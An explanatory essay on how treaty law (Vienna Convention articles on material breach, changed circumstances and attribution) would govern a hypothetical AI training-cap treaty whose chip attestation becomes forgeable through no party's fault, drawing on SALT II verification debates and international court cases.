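# Treaty breach, changed circumstances and withdrawal when verification fails through no party's fault

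## What a no-fault verification failure is

Arms control treaties usually set a limit and provide some way of checking it, which diplomats call verification. For example, states may agree to hold no more than a set number of missiles, then monitor one another with satellites, sensors or visiting inspectors. When one state turns out to have cheated, the law of treaties gives the others a fairly clear set of responses. The law is much less clear when the checking equipment proves worthless but every party has kept its word.

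A no-fault verification failure occurs when an agreed verification measure stops producing reliable output, and no party's violation, concealment or sabotage is the cause. A sensor has failed in this sense if it goes dead, or if it keeps sending reports but an outsider has learned to forge them. The second kind of failure is worse because the reports look the same as they did before.

As of early October 2026, no binding treaty limits the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Drafts exist, including one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who concede that the political will for it is missing. One way to check a limit on AI training is attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement of what software it is running or what computation it has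 done. Researchers have already published ways to break the attestation built into commercial hardware, and a treaty that relied on attestation could lose its means of verification in the same way.

### An invented treaty

The example used from here on is invented, numbers included. States A, B and C sign a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs. Behind the cap stand three verification layers, that is, separate means of checking compliance. In any given year attestation would catch a forbidden run with probability 0.8, monitoring of power and network traffic with probability 0.5, and on-site inspection with probability 0.4. If the layers work independently, a cheat escapes only by slipping past all of them, so the chance of detection is

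1 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.94

Then a university group in a country outside the treaty publishes a paper showing that the chips' statements can be forged. Attestation can no longer help detect a forbidden run, so the chance of detecting one within a year falls to 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.70. The chance that a run goes unnoticed for a year has risen fivefold, from 6 per cent to 30 per cent.

The 0.70 figure is optimistic because it assumes that inspection works independently of attestation. If inspectors had been using attestation logs to decide which data centres to visit, then without trustworthy logs they would have to choose more or less at random. Inspection's chance of detecting a violation would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the total would drop to 1 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.55.

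The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), an Ohio State University paper on the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, used similar arithmetic. It argued that a secret Soviet missile programme would have to pass through four stages that American intelligence could observe: development, testing, production and deployment. Even with a one-in-two chance of detection at each stage, which the paper described as far too pessimistic, the chance of escaping notice at all four was about 0.06. This calculation also assumes that the chances of detection at each stage are independent. If the same sensor covers testing and deployment, losing it makes detection less likely at both stages.

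### What the parties still owe each other

After the paper appears, State A still owes everything it promised before. The Vienna Convention of 1969, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), is the main code on how states make, perform and leave treaties. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Some states at the drafting conference wanted softer wording, such as "every valid treaty", but the conference rejected it. The Secretary of State's report in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971) describes this rejection as the conference's most significant action on these articles, because the softer wording might have encouraged a state to stop performing a treaty before establishing its legal case.

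Under Article 42, a treaty can be terminated or suspended, or a party can withdraw from it, only under the treaty's own provisions or those of the Convention. A therefore cannot simply declare that an unverifiable treaty is not binding. The treaty may provide a ground for ending or suspending A's obligations, or all the parties may consent to this (Articles 54 and 57). Otherwise, A must rely on one of the Convention's other grounds, such as another party's material breach or a fundamental change of circumstances.

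What A may do also depends on which remedy it wants. Suspension temporarily releases the parties from performance. Under Article 72 the treaty otherwise stays in force between them, and they must refrain from acts tending to obstruct its resumption. Withdrawal is one party's permanent exit. If A withdraws, B and C remain bound to each other, whereas in a two-party treaty A's withdrawal would end the treaty. Termination ends the treaty for everyone. Under Article 70 it releases the parties from future performance but does not affect the rights and legal situations that past performance created. The choice matters for an AI cap because a suspended cap can resume once engineers repair attestation, although nobody can undo a training run completed in the meantime.

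The United States signed the Convention on 24 April 1970 and has never ratified it, but the Convention's rules may still bind it as custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as obligatory. Under Article 4, the Convention applies as a treaty only to agreements that states conclude after it enters into force for them, but the article preserves any rule that would bind them independently of the Convention. Article 38 allows for a treaty rule to bind non-parties as custom. The Secretary of State's report, written more than eight years before the Convention entered into force in January 1980, described it as the "authoritative guide to current treaty law and practice".

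Some articles have a stronger claim to be custom than others, and the report's wording hints at which. It calls the right to respond to a material breach (Article 60) a "long-standing doctrine" and describes the rule on changed circumstances (Article 62) as a careful version of one that jurists widely recognised. It calls the rule on impossibility of performance (Article 61) only "reasonable". It presents the procedures for settling disputes as an American objective achieved at the conference, which suggests they were new law. The report gives the view of a single government that was asking its Senate to ratify the treaty, but it is good evidence that the United States accepted the core rules even without the treaty. If the United States joined an AI agreement, those customary rules would apply to any issue the agreement's text did not address.

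### Where fault begins

State B's attestation reports could lose their value, or the cap could lose its force, in at least five other ways. In each, a party bears some responsibility.

B might cheat by training a model above the cap. That violates the limit itself, but the verification system may still be working, and if A finds out, it has worked. B might instead sabotage the chips so that they misreport. To State A, this could look exactly like an innocent failure, and the difference lies entirely in who did it. If a criminal gang or a fourth state tampered with the chips without help from A, B or C, the failure is still no-fault as between those three. Whether a failure counts as no-fault can therefore depend heavily on attribution, which tends to be slow and contested for computer intrusions.

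Refusal of access is easier to recognise. The equipment works and the inspectors have arrived, but B won't let them in. A pause that both sides accept is a separate case. For example, the United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START, their 2010 nuclear arms treaty, at the start of the pandemic in 2020.

Negligent upkeep is the least clear boundary. Suppose B skips security updates and its meters drift out of calibration. If the treaty requires B to maintain the equipment, B has violated it and is at fault for the failure. If the treaty doesn't cover maintenance, A has to argue from the general duty of good faith in Article 26, which is a harder case to win. A determined lawyer can find some lapse behind nearly any technical failure, so a treaty that doesn't specify who maintains what leaves room for this argument.

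The last of the five is concealment. B's engineers discover that the chips are forgeable, and B keeps quiet. If B knew during the negotiations and deceived the others into signing, Article 49 lets them invoke the fraud as invalidating their consent, though it does not settle whether silence alone amounts to fraudulent conduct. If B learned of the flaw only after signature, nobody is at fault for the flaw itself, but B is at fault for staying silent, and from then on the failure no longer counts as no-fault.

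Fault matters legally because Articles 61 and 62 both bar a party from relying on a situation that its own breach produced. B cannot wreck its meters in violation of the treaty and then plead that the treaty has become impossible to perform or that circumstances have changed.

In practice, a finding of "no fault" will often be provisional, because the failure itself destroys some of the evidence needed to confirm it. If the chips have been forgeable for two years, A knows that B could have cheated during that time, and no attestation record can prove that B didn't.

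### Old flaws and new breaks

The definition covers two kinds of failure. A latent flaw is a defect that existed when the treaty was concluded but was discovered later. A supervening break is a failure caused by something that happened after the treaty was concluded.

In the example, suppose the chips already had the defect when they left the factory, before anyone signed. Then the detection probability was never 0.94. It was 0.70 when A, B and C concluded the treaty, though they did not know it, and the university's paper changed their beliefs but not the hardware. Suppose instead that the chips were sound at signature, and a leak of the manufacturer's signing keys compromised them three years later. Then the detection probability was 0.94 until the leak.

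This difference matters because of the Convention's wording. Article 62 concerns a change from the circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty. Article 48, on error, concerns a fact or situation that a state assumed to exist at that time. A defect as old as the treaty is therefore hard to describe as a change under Article 62, and a leak in the third year is not an error at signature under Article 48.

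Many real failures would fall somewhere between latent flaws and supervening breaks. A signature scheme may be secure against every computer that exists when the treaty is signed, then be broken by a mathematical advance five years later. In one sense the weakness was always there, since the mathematics did not change. A more workable test would call the flaw latent if a capable adversary could have defeated the measure with the means available when the treaty was concluded, and the break supervening if the attack needed knowledge or machines that did not yet exist. Parties could reasonably disagree about how capable that adversary should be, and the answer may rest on classified information.

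### Losing one layer or losing confidence in the whole

State A has lost attestation but has not necessarily lost verification. American politicians argued over a similar distinction for much of 1979. The CIA had run two listening posts in northern Iran, at Behshahr near the Caspian and on a mountaintop near Kabkan, to follow Soviet missile tests. *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases* (2024), hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, reprints press reports from that spring. Technicians abandoned Behshahr on 31 January, during the Iranian revolution, and the Kabkan staff left in late February after revolutionaries had held them captive. When two American correspondents visited Behshahr in May, the machinery was still running but nobody was there to operate it. Iranian airmen were keeping the radar dome air-conditioned and the generators full of fuel.

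The Soviet Union had not caused any of this, but the loss affected the treaty that Washington was about to conclude with it. SALT II would allow each side one new intercontinental missile, and an existing missile would count as new if its key characteristics changed by more than 5 per cent. According to Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979), the Iranian posts had worked in tandem with spy satellites to establish these characteristics, including length, diameter and launch weight. The posts and satellites depended on each other, much as the inspectors in the invented example depended on their logs.

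The Press (1979), a New Zealand newspaper, relayed reports that CIA director Stansfield Turner thought it would take five years to make up the loss. Defense Secretary Harold Brown did not really dispute this. In the statement printed in The New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979), he expected the full capability back in 1983 or 1984, but estimated that regaining enough of it to verify SALT II adequately would take only about a year. Each new Soviet missile needed some 20 test flights over several years, and the United States would judge the whole programme from many sources, so it could tolerate missing a few flights. Senator Jake Garn of Utah thought nothing could make up for the lost posts and called verification impossible.

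The Mershon Center's paper supports Brown's distinction between military intelligence, which seeks to know everything about a missile, and verification, which needs only the qualities that a treaty limits. The paper treats this distinction as the key to the worry over Iran. Senator John Glenn was not satisfied. He told Time that analysts regarded telemetry, the performance data that a missile transmits in flight, as key, and that Brown played it down. But Glenn wanted to replace the lost monitoring and keep the treaty, so he proposed that Moscow give advance notice of every missile test to allow American ships, planes and satellites to be in position.

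By October 1979, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor* rated most of the treaty's numerical limits as checkable with high or high-moderate confidence. Limits on the qualities of weapons were far harder to check because this required many systems together. The committee warned that some components of the monitoring network were "fragile" and needed backup.

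The Senate never ratified SALT II, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 makes it impossible to say how much the loss of the monitoring posts in Iran contributed. The episode also didn't test the law, because the treaty was not in force when the posts stopped operating and the United States had no obligation under it to suspend. In addition, the posts were American intelligence sites that Moscow had never agreed to as verification equipment.

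The 1979 debate supplies a standard for judging the verification that remains. By the Mershon definition, verification was adequate if the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter a significant violation. A crude version for the invented treaty compares State C's possible gains and losses. Let G be what C gains from a successful secret run, and L what it loses if caught. C can expect to lose by cheating whenever the probability of detection exceeds G / (G + L). If gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so a detection probability of 0.55 is enough. If the gain is twice the loss, the threshold is about 0.67, so 0.70 is just enough and 0.55 is not. If the gain is ten times the loss, the threshold is about 0.91, which the treaty met before the university's paper and misses afterwards, whatever the inspectors do. A and B can agree on every detection probability and still disagree,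 in good faith, about which threshold applies to C.

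## Is it a material breach?

State A's lawyers would probably turn first to Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which covers material breach by another party, the best-established reason for ceasing to perform a treaty. If the loss of attestation is a material breach, A does not have to argue about what the parties foresaw or assumed when they signed.

Article 60(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as printed by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not sanction or a violation of a provision essential to achieving the treaty's object or purpose. Article 60(5) exempts provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, such as bans on reprisals, but a cap on training runs contains no such provision.

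The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) explains why the article is a compromise. The Commission is the United Nations body of jurists that prepared the Convention's draft. Some jurists wanted the innocent party to have an unqualified right to leave, since there was no effective international means of enforcing the treaty. Others feared that a state would allege a trivial or even fictitious breach to escape a treaty it now found embarrassing. Past disputes gave little guidance, because many states that denounced treaties had decided to leave for other reasons and would not discuss the law seriously.

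The Commission limited the right to serious breaches, and it agreed that even a serious breach does not end a treaty by itself. The injured party may only "invoke" the breach as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty. If the other side contests the claim, the two must try to settle the dispute peacefully.

### The argument for a breach

State A could argue in three steps:

1. The treaty's verification provisions are essential to its purpose.
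2. Verification has failed.
3. Therefore there has been a material breach.

The first step is strong. The International Law Commission preferred the term "material" breach to "fundamental" because it worried that "fundamental" would cover only provisions directly touching the treaty's central purpose. It said that ancillary provisions may also be essential to carrying out the treaty effectively, and may have done much to persuade a party to join. Verification clauses fit that description well. The cap is the central promise of the invented treaty, but A might never have accepted it without a way to check on B and C.

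A still has to show that the attestation clause in particular was essential, and the other two layers make this harder. If deterring State C takes a detection probability of about 0.91, the treaty exceeds that level only with attestation, so the clause looks essential. If 0.5 is enough, the other two layers already exceed it, and C could say that attestation was useful but that the treaty works without it. The second step also overstates the facts, because two of the three layers remain.

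The argument fails at the third step. Article 60 requires a repudiation or a violation, and its first two paragraphs refer to a breach "by one of the parties". The university that published the paper owed A nothing under the treaty, and nothing in the story so far shows that B or C failed to do something they had promised.

In an arbitration that the Commission discussed, Peru claimed that Chile had prevented the plebiscite provided for in the Treaty of Ancón and had thereby released Peru from its own obligations. The arbitrator, President Coolidge, rejected the claim. He reasoned that abuses of administration could end such an agreement only if they produced conditions serious enough to frustrate its purpose, and Peru had not shown this. On that reasoning, a state must show both a wrong by the other party and grave damage to the treaty's purpose. State A can perhaps show the damage, but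 not a wrong by the other party.

The repudiation limb doesn't help A either, and it could be used against A. If A announces that the treaty is over because nobody can verify compliance, and no rule of the Convention supports that announcement, A has itself repudiated the treaty. The Commission regarded any unjustified repudiation as a material breach, so B and C would then have Article 60 rights against A.

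### Breach without blame

A's better reply is to accept that B was not at fault and argue that B is in breach anyway, rather than to insist on the three steps.

The law of state responsibility does not generally require carelessness or bad intent for a breach. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), conduct is wrongful if it is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's international obligations. Unless the obligation itself requires a particular state of mind, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". The commentary adds that the standard may involve negligence or a lack of due diligence in one treaty and neither in another. There is no presumption in favour of any of these standards, so the test depends on the particular obligation.

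Lawyers often distinguish obligations of result, which require a state to bring about an outcome, from obligations of conduct, which require it to make a certain effort. A single treaty can contain both, as the International Court of Justice's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011) illustrates. The case concerned a 1995 accord between Greece and the country now called North Macedonia. Article 7(2) required North Macedonia to stop using a certain symbol "in any way". An army regiment used it, and the Court found a breach without asking whether the government had intended or tolerated this. Article 7(1) required both states to discourage private acts likely to incite hostility. Billboards showing an altered Greek flag went up in Skopje, but the Court found no breach because the evidence showed that the government had at least issued a statement distancing itself from them. The Court also found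 that damage to Greek diplomatic property did not by itself prove a failure to discourage it.

Suppose the invented treaty says that each party "shall maintain functioning attestation" in its data centres. This reads as an obligation of result. State B bought the chips in good faith and installed every update, and its chips are still signing statements when the university's paper appears. B may say that they are functioning, but A will answer that "functioning" must mean more than producing output, since the purpose of attestation is to let others rely on it. A has the better reading, because others cannot rely on a signature that a cheat can forge. On that reading, B is in breach from the moment attestation stopped being reliable, even though it could have done nothing to prevent this. If the flaw was latent from the start, B has been in breach since the treaty entered into force.

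The failure still counts as a no-fault verification failure, because the broken technology caused the violation, not the other way around. B might also have an excuse such as force majeure, but that is a separate question from whether B did what the clause required.

A should be careful with this argument, because A has data centres too, and if all three states use the same chips, the same argument would put A, B and C in breach together. Article 60 is written for one "defaulting State" and others that have complied, and it does not address a treaty that every party has breached at once. Read literally, it might allow each state to invoke the breaches of the other two. But the Commission's stated principle in 1966 was that a party need not perform when the other party fails to, so A has a weak claim against B for a failure that A shares. The argument is much stronger if only B uses the defective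 chips.

Article 60(3) requires the violated provision to be essential but doesn't specify how serious the violation must be. On that wording, an hour's outage in one data centre could count as a material breach of an absolute duty to maintain attestation. The 1966 commentary, however, describes the Commission as unanimous that the breach must be serious. Requiring a serious breach seems more sensible for equipment that will sometimes fail, but a negotiator who wants that requirement should write it into the treaty.

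Now suppose the clause says that each party "shall take all reasonable measures to maintain attestation". When the paper is published, B has not breached this clause. To show a violation, A would have to identify a reasonable measure that B neglected, perhaps a security update it skipped or a published warning about the chip design that it ignored. But the duty continues after publication, so B's compliance then depends on how it responds. Reasonable measures in the following weeks might include sharing logs, installing a patch and moving the treaty's workloads to chips without the flaw.

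The labels are of limited importance. According to the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary, the distinction can help to establish when a breach occurred, but it is not exclusive and seems to have no specific consequences under the Articles. IHRDA, an African human rights organisation, reproduces this passage in its case-law database. According to a text in the collection of CEJIL, a human rights organisation in the Americas, the Commission left the distinction out of the final Articles, and it has had no real impact on international case law. The Commission preferred to make breach depend on "the precise terms of the obligation", along with its interpretation, its purpose and the facts. A would therefore do better to argue about what "maintain" and "functioning" mean than about which category the clause belongs to.

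### When an innocent failure turns into a violation

Even under the softer wording, B's innocence may not last. It can lose it in at least three ways after the technology breaks.

B might hide the flaw. The International Law Commission treats omissions as no different in principle from positive acts, and cites the Corfu Channel case of 1949 as an example. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its waters and did nothing to warn other states. "Must have known" matters for A because A will rarely have B's internal messages about the chips and will have to rely on inference. If engineers at a government laboratory in B reproduced the attack in March and B first mentioned it in September, A can argue that the violation began in the spring.

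The Corfu Channel case establishes that a state can incur responsibility by failing to warn, but under Article 60 silence is a material breach only if it violates an essential provision of the treaty in question. A clause such as "each party shall report any known defect within seven days" would be such a provision. The duty to take all reasonable measures would probably also qualify, because a host that conceals a flaw prevents the others from helping to repair it. If the treaty contains neither, A can rely only on the general duty of good faith.

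B might also refuse a repair. If the manufacturer issues a patch that takes a weekend to install and B declines it, B has clearly failed to take a reasonable measure. If the only remedy is to replace every chip in the country, B can fairly say that it needs time, and A would struggle to show a violation after a month. Between those extremes, the parties would argue about cost and delay, and they would have no agreed figure for either unless the treaty contains one.

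The clearest case is a refusal of a substitute check. Suppose the treaty says that if attestation fails, inspectors may visit any declared data centre at short notice, and that these visits would raise inspection's chance of catching a forbidden run from 0.4 to 0.8. With attestation gone, the overall probability of detection would then be

1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.90

If B instead bars inspectors altogether, it deliberately violates a specific clause, so A no longer needs to prove anything about the chips. The clause is essential because, without inspectors, only power and network monitoring is left, and the probability for B's territory falls to 0.50.

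All this depends on the treaty requiring the substitute. If it doesn't, B can lawfully refuse any extra inspections A proposes, however suspicious that looks, and A would be left with an unverified cap and no breach. B might have an honest reason to refuse, such as protecting commercial secrets in its data centres.

### Flaws made by a private manufacturer

A may instead blame B for making the chips. Suppose engineers at a private company based in B made the design mistake. The International Law Commission's starting point is that a state is responsible for its own organs and for those acting under their direction, instigation or control. A state is not responsible for a company merely because the company is based there, so the design error is not B's act.

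A state's money and influence do not easily change this. The Commission relies on the International Court of Justice's judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The Court held that heavy subsidies and other support from the United States were not enough to make the contra rebels' acts American acts. To be responsible for the violations that Nicaragua alleged, the United States would have needed effective control over the operations in which they occurred. By analogy, B's subsidies to its chip industry would not make a faulty signature scheme an act of B. An order from B's intelligence service to leave a secret way in would, but B would then have sabotaged the verification system, so the failure would not be innocent.

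State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct an act of the state. The commentary describes a case in which a state-owned Iranian oil company had seized property. The seizure did not count as an act of the state because nobody proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, a company's conduct did count as the state's when the state had used its control of the company to achieve a particular result, or when the company was exercising public powers. If B delegates the official certification of treaty chips to a company, this work may therefore count as B's conduct, although the company's ordinary design work does not. A would still need to find a treaty duty that the certification had violated.

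B can also become responsible for a company's conduct after the fact. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Iranian authorities approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the Court held that this turned the occupation into an act of the state. Similarly, if the chipmaker hid the flaw and B's government, on learning of this, formally adopted the company's decision as its own, the concealment would become B's conduct. Merely expressing support for the company would not be enough, because the Commission requires the state to identify the conduct and make it its own.

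Attribution matters much less if the treaty contains the absolute wording. Under "shall maintain functioning attestation", A does not need to show that the company's mistake was B's act, because B promised an outcome in its data centres and did not deliver it. The Commission's rules on attribution also allow a state to give "a specific undertaking or guarantee" that makes it answerable for others, and a treaty could add one covering manufacturers by name. A state that hosts the chips but does not make them should think hard before accepting such a clause, since it would be guaranteeing the work of foreign engineers whom it cannot supervise.

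### Who may react

Suppose B has crossed the line and refused the substitute inspections. What A may do next depends on the number of parties.

If A and B were the only parties, Article 60(1) would allow A to invoke the breach as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending it in whole or in part. Because C is also a party, Article 60(2) provides three possibilities.

Under Article 60(2)(a), A and C may suspend or terminate the treaty by unanimous agreement, either in their relations with B alone or among all three. Two states might agree quickly, but in a treaty with sixty parties, a single ally of B could prevent unanimity.

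A can act alone under Article 60(2)(b) if the breach specially affects it, but only by suspending the treaty between itself and B. A might qualify if B had barred A's inspectors and admitted C's. The International Law Commission gave a lone state no right to terminate a multilateral treaty because the other parties have interests in it too. Suspension is nearly useless for a training cap, however, because A would still violate its obligation to C if it trained a model above the cap.

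The Commission saw this problem in disarmament treaties and wrote what became Article 60(2)(c) to deal with it. A state that rearmed in response to one cheat would violate its obligations to all the innocent parties, but if it did nothing it might be unable to protect itself. The provision therefore covers treaties of such a character that one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party" with respect to further performance. The Commission's draft said simply that any party except the defaulting state could suspend the treaty with respect to itself. Under the final text, such a party invokes the breach as a ground for suspension, as in the other cases, and may suspend the treaty in whole or in part. It does not first need the other parties' agreement.

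A cap on training runs probably has the necessary character. Each state holds back because the others do, and a secret lead by one would threaten the rest. The International Law Commission's 2001 commentary calls such obligations "interdependent", meaning that one state's performance is a necessary condition of performance by all the others. C could object that B has only kept out inspectors and that nobody has shown a run above the cap. But A's position has already changed a good deal if it cannot find out whether B is cheating, and accepting the objection would reward B for refusing inspections. The objection would be stronger if B's only failure were a minor lapse in record-keeping.

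Even Article 60(2)(c) doesn't let A withdraw. A may only suspend the treaty, and suspending all of it releases A from the cap towards C as well, although C has done nothing wrong. A partial suspension would do less damage. For example, A could stop sharing its attestation data with B and C while continuing to observe the cap.

Suspension may also be the wrong remedy for A. The 2001 commentary notes that suspending or terminating an obligation may do little for the injured state, which may mainly want the other side to stop the violation and make reparation. Any breach, however small, gives rise to responsibility, whereas only a material breach supports suspension under Article 60. So A need not prove that B's failure to install a patch was material before demanding that B install it.

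Under Article 60(4), any provision in the treaty "applicable in the event of a breach" overrides these default rules. The parties could therefore require a month of consultation before anyone suspends, or let a majority expel a violator. Article 60(4) does not help A when nobody has breached, because it only preserves clauses about breach. A clause that allowed suspension after an innocent failure would be valid because the parties are free to agree on their own grounds for suspension, not because of Article 60(4).

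### How strictly the Court tests the plea

States make accusations of material breach readily, as Russia did against the United States when it suspended New START in 2023. Proving one before a court is another matter, and Greece's defence in the Interim Accord case shows how it can fail. (The Court had also been strict in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube.)

In the 1995 accord, Greece agreed not to object to its neighbour's admission to NATO, but in 2008 it objected. One of its defences was that the objection could count as a response to the neighbour's own material breaches. The International Court of Justice examined each alleged breach, ranging from school textbooks to the renaming of an airport, and found that Greece had established only one, a regiment's use of a prohibited symbol in 2004. That use had ended the same year, after Greece raised the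 matter.

The Court held that this incident could not be a material breach. It did not say whether the provision was not important enough or the violation was too slight, so the judgment leaves open how serious a violation of an essential provision must be. The Court also rejected the defence because Greece had not shown that its objection in 2008 was a response to the incident, which had happened about four years earlier. By fifteen votes to one, the Court found that Greece had breached the accord.

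Greece had also invoked the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, under which a party may withhold performance while the other party fails to perform. State A might like this doctrine because it could avoid some of the limits in Article 60. The Court declined to decide whether the doctrine is part of modern international law, since Greece had not met even its own version of the conditions. Relying on it would therefore be a considerable risk for A. A would also still need to show that B had failed to perform, which it could not do after an innocent failure.

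If the AI treaty requires A to notify B of a suspected defect, a speech in A's legislature may not count as notice. In the airport dispute, the accord required a state that objected to the use of its historic symbols to bring the matter to the other side's attention. Greece's foreign minister had told a parliamentary meeting that the renaming was a breach, but the Court saw no evidence that Greece had communicated this to its neighbour, and it found the breach unproven.

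Suppose B installed a security patch three months late in 2029, and A announces in 2032 that it will exceed the cap because a rival outside the treaty is catching up. If A's lawyers then cite the late patch as a material breach, they would have to show that it was serious enough to qualify and that A was responding to it. A's announcement would be the best evidence against the second point.

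## Is it a fundamental change of circumstances?

If B and C have complied with the treaty, State A can argue instead that circumstances have changed since it signed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a party end, leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Lawyers call this doctrine *rebus sic stantibus*, roughly "as things stand". States that have pleaded it before international courts have nearly always lost, although it seems well suited to a no-fault verification failure.

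Circumstances are always changing, so a state that wants to escape a treaty can usually find a change to cite. The International Law Commission observed in 1966 that almost all modern jurists accepted the doctrine, "however reluctantly". Earlier writers had explained it as an unspoken term in every perpetual treaty. The Commission rejected this as a fiction, because most negotiators give no thought to such a change and would probably have made other arrangements if they had. It wrote an objective rule instead and dropped the Latin name. It also put the rule in the negative: a party may not invoke a change unless it meets every condition. The commentary lists five:

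1. The change is in circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty.
2. The change is fundamental.
3. The parties did not foresee it.
4. The existence of those circumstances was an essential basis of the parties' consent.
5. The effect of the change is radically to transform the scope of the obligations that remain.

The Commission's draft mentioned only termination and withdrawal. The final article also allows suspension.

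### What the parties relied on

A break that happens after signature, such as a leak of the signing keys in the third year, easily meets the first condition. If the flaw already existed at signature, A would have to argue that the circumstance that changed was the absence of any known attack, which lasted until the university published its paper. That fairly describes what changed in practice, since few potential cheats could have forged a statement before someone showed them how. But a tribunal might well reply that A is describing a mistake, which the Convention covers in a separate rule on error.

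Whether the change is fundamental depends on how much verification the treaty needed. As Kirgis (2001) points out in *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, the Convention does not define "fundamental". If the remaining layers can still deter C, the parties lose only a safety margin when detection drops from 0.94 to 0.70. If they cannot, the change can fairly be called fundamental. Duration also matters, because A would struggle to call the change fundamental if a patch will restore attestation in two months.

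A must also show that the lost circumstance was an essential basis of the consent of "the parties", in the plural, so it is not enough that A's own legislature cared about attestation. A's best evidence would be the treaty's text, such as a preamble in which the parties say that they accept the cap because they can verify it. C can reply, as it would to a claim of material breach, that the parties relied on verification as a whole and that two layers still work.

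This condition also excludes many complaints that have nothing to do with verification. The International Law Commission concluded that general changes quite outside the treaty could count only if they altered an essential basis of consent. If a rival outside the treaty catches up with A's AI companies, A cannot use Article 62 unless the parties had relied on outsiders staying behind. A new government in A that dislikes the cap has an even weaker case. The Commission's members agreed that a change of policy alone could not normally support the plea, although some would not rule it out for a treaty of alliance after a radical political realignment.

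A should also act quickly. In the Free Zones case of 1932, France argued that changed circumstances had ended Switzerland's rights to customs-free zones near Geneva, which dated from 1815 and 1816. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court, agreed with Switzerland that the parties had not relied on the circumstances France cited, and that France had waited unreasonably long after they changed. If A carries on under the cap for three years after the university's paper appears, B will say that the treaty evidently works without attestation.

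### The Danube dams

The leading case on Article 62 concerns a system of dams and locks on the Danube, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build jointly at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work on its share in 1989, after years of protest over the environmental effects. Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute that would divert the river inside its own territory. Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October. Slovakia inherited the dispute, and in 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected every ground Hungary had given for termination.

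Hungary pleaded changed circumstances, citing the end of socialism, the project's falling profitability, and the growth of environmental knowledge and law. *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?* (Kulaga, 2019) reports that the Court held that the old political and economic systems were not closely enough linked to the treaty's object and purpose to be an essential basis of consent. The Court accepted that the project might be less profitable than the parties had expected in 1977, but not that this had radically transformed their obligations. It also found that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen. The treaty's articles on water quality and the protection of nature allowed the parties to take new knowledge into account.

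Those articles also weakened Hungary's separate plea that the treaty had become impossible to perform. The Court reasoned that the treaty let both sides adjust the project by negotiation, and that if joint operation of the dams was no longer possible, this was largely because Hungary had not built its part.

Hungary had also pleaded ecological necessity. The Court thought the dangers too uncertain and too distant, and said Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways. Even a successful plea would only have excused Hungary's failure to perform while the emergency lasted, and could not have ended the treaty. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* reads the judgment as limiting a state's ways out of a treaty to those in the Vienna Convention. On that reading, A could not present its worry about AI as a free-standing emergency.

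Hungary's argument from breach failed because Hungary announced termination too early. The Court held that Czechoslovakia was entitled to build the substitute works and violated the treaty only when it diverted the water, five months after Hungary's announcement. If B said that it planned to move its training runs to chips without attestation, A would similarly have to wait until B did so, or find a rule that the announcement itself violated. The Court also held that the treaty was still in force even though both sides had violated it for years, which weighs against the idea that a treaty lapses by itself when its verification fails.

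### What counts as foreseen

Anyone who negotiates an AI treaty will know that security technology breaks, but not which chip will fail, when, or how. A's case therefore depends on how precisely the parties must have foreseen the event for it to count as foreseen.

In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, takes "foreseen" in Article 62 literally. A change falls outside the article only if the parties actually foresaw it, not merely if they could have. He treats this as a question of fact, with a burden of proof. He reasons that parties who foresaw a change and made no provision for it evidently did not think it fundamental enough to need one.

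*Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, applies a broader test. It concedes that Ukraine may not have imagined a war on the present scale when it joined the landmine ban, but argues that Ukraine could have foreseen some kind of armed conflict. By the same reasoning, A could have foreseen some kind of security failure, so its plea would almost always fail.

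Kolb's test is closer to the wording of Article 62, but the Danube judgment weighs against it. The negotiators of 1977 could hardly have known what ecologists would learn by 1992, yet the Court found that this knowledge was not completely unforeseen. A should therefore expect a tribunal to describe the event in fairly general terms, as "a failure of attestation" rather than "this attack on this chip".

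Even on Kolb's test, A's own records could defeat its claim. If A's legislature held hearings on forgeable chips before ratifying the treaty, B would only need to produce the transcript. Critics raised a similar objection in March 2019, when Britain's Attorney General suggested that the country might leave the Northern Ireland part of its withdrawal agreement with the European Union on the ground of changed circumstances. As Kulaga recounts, they argued that Britain could not later call a change unforeseen if it had already thought of it when concluding the treaty.

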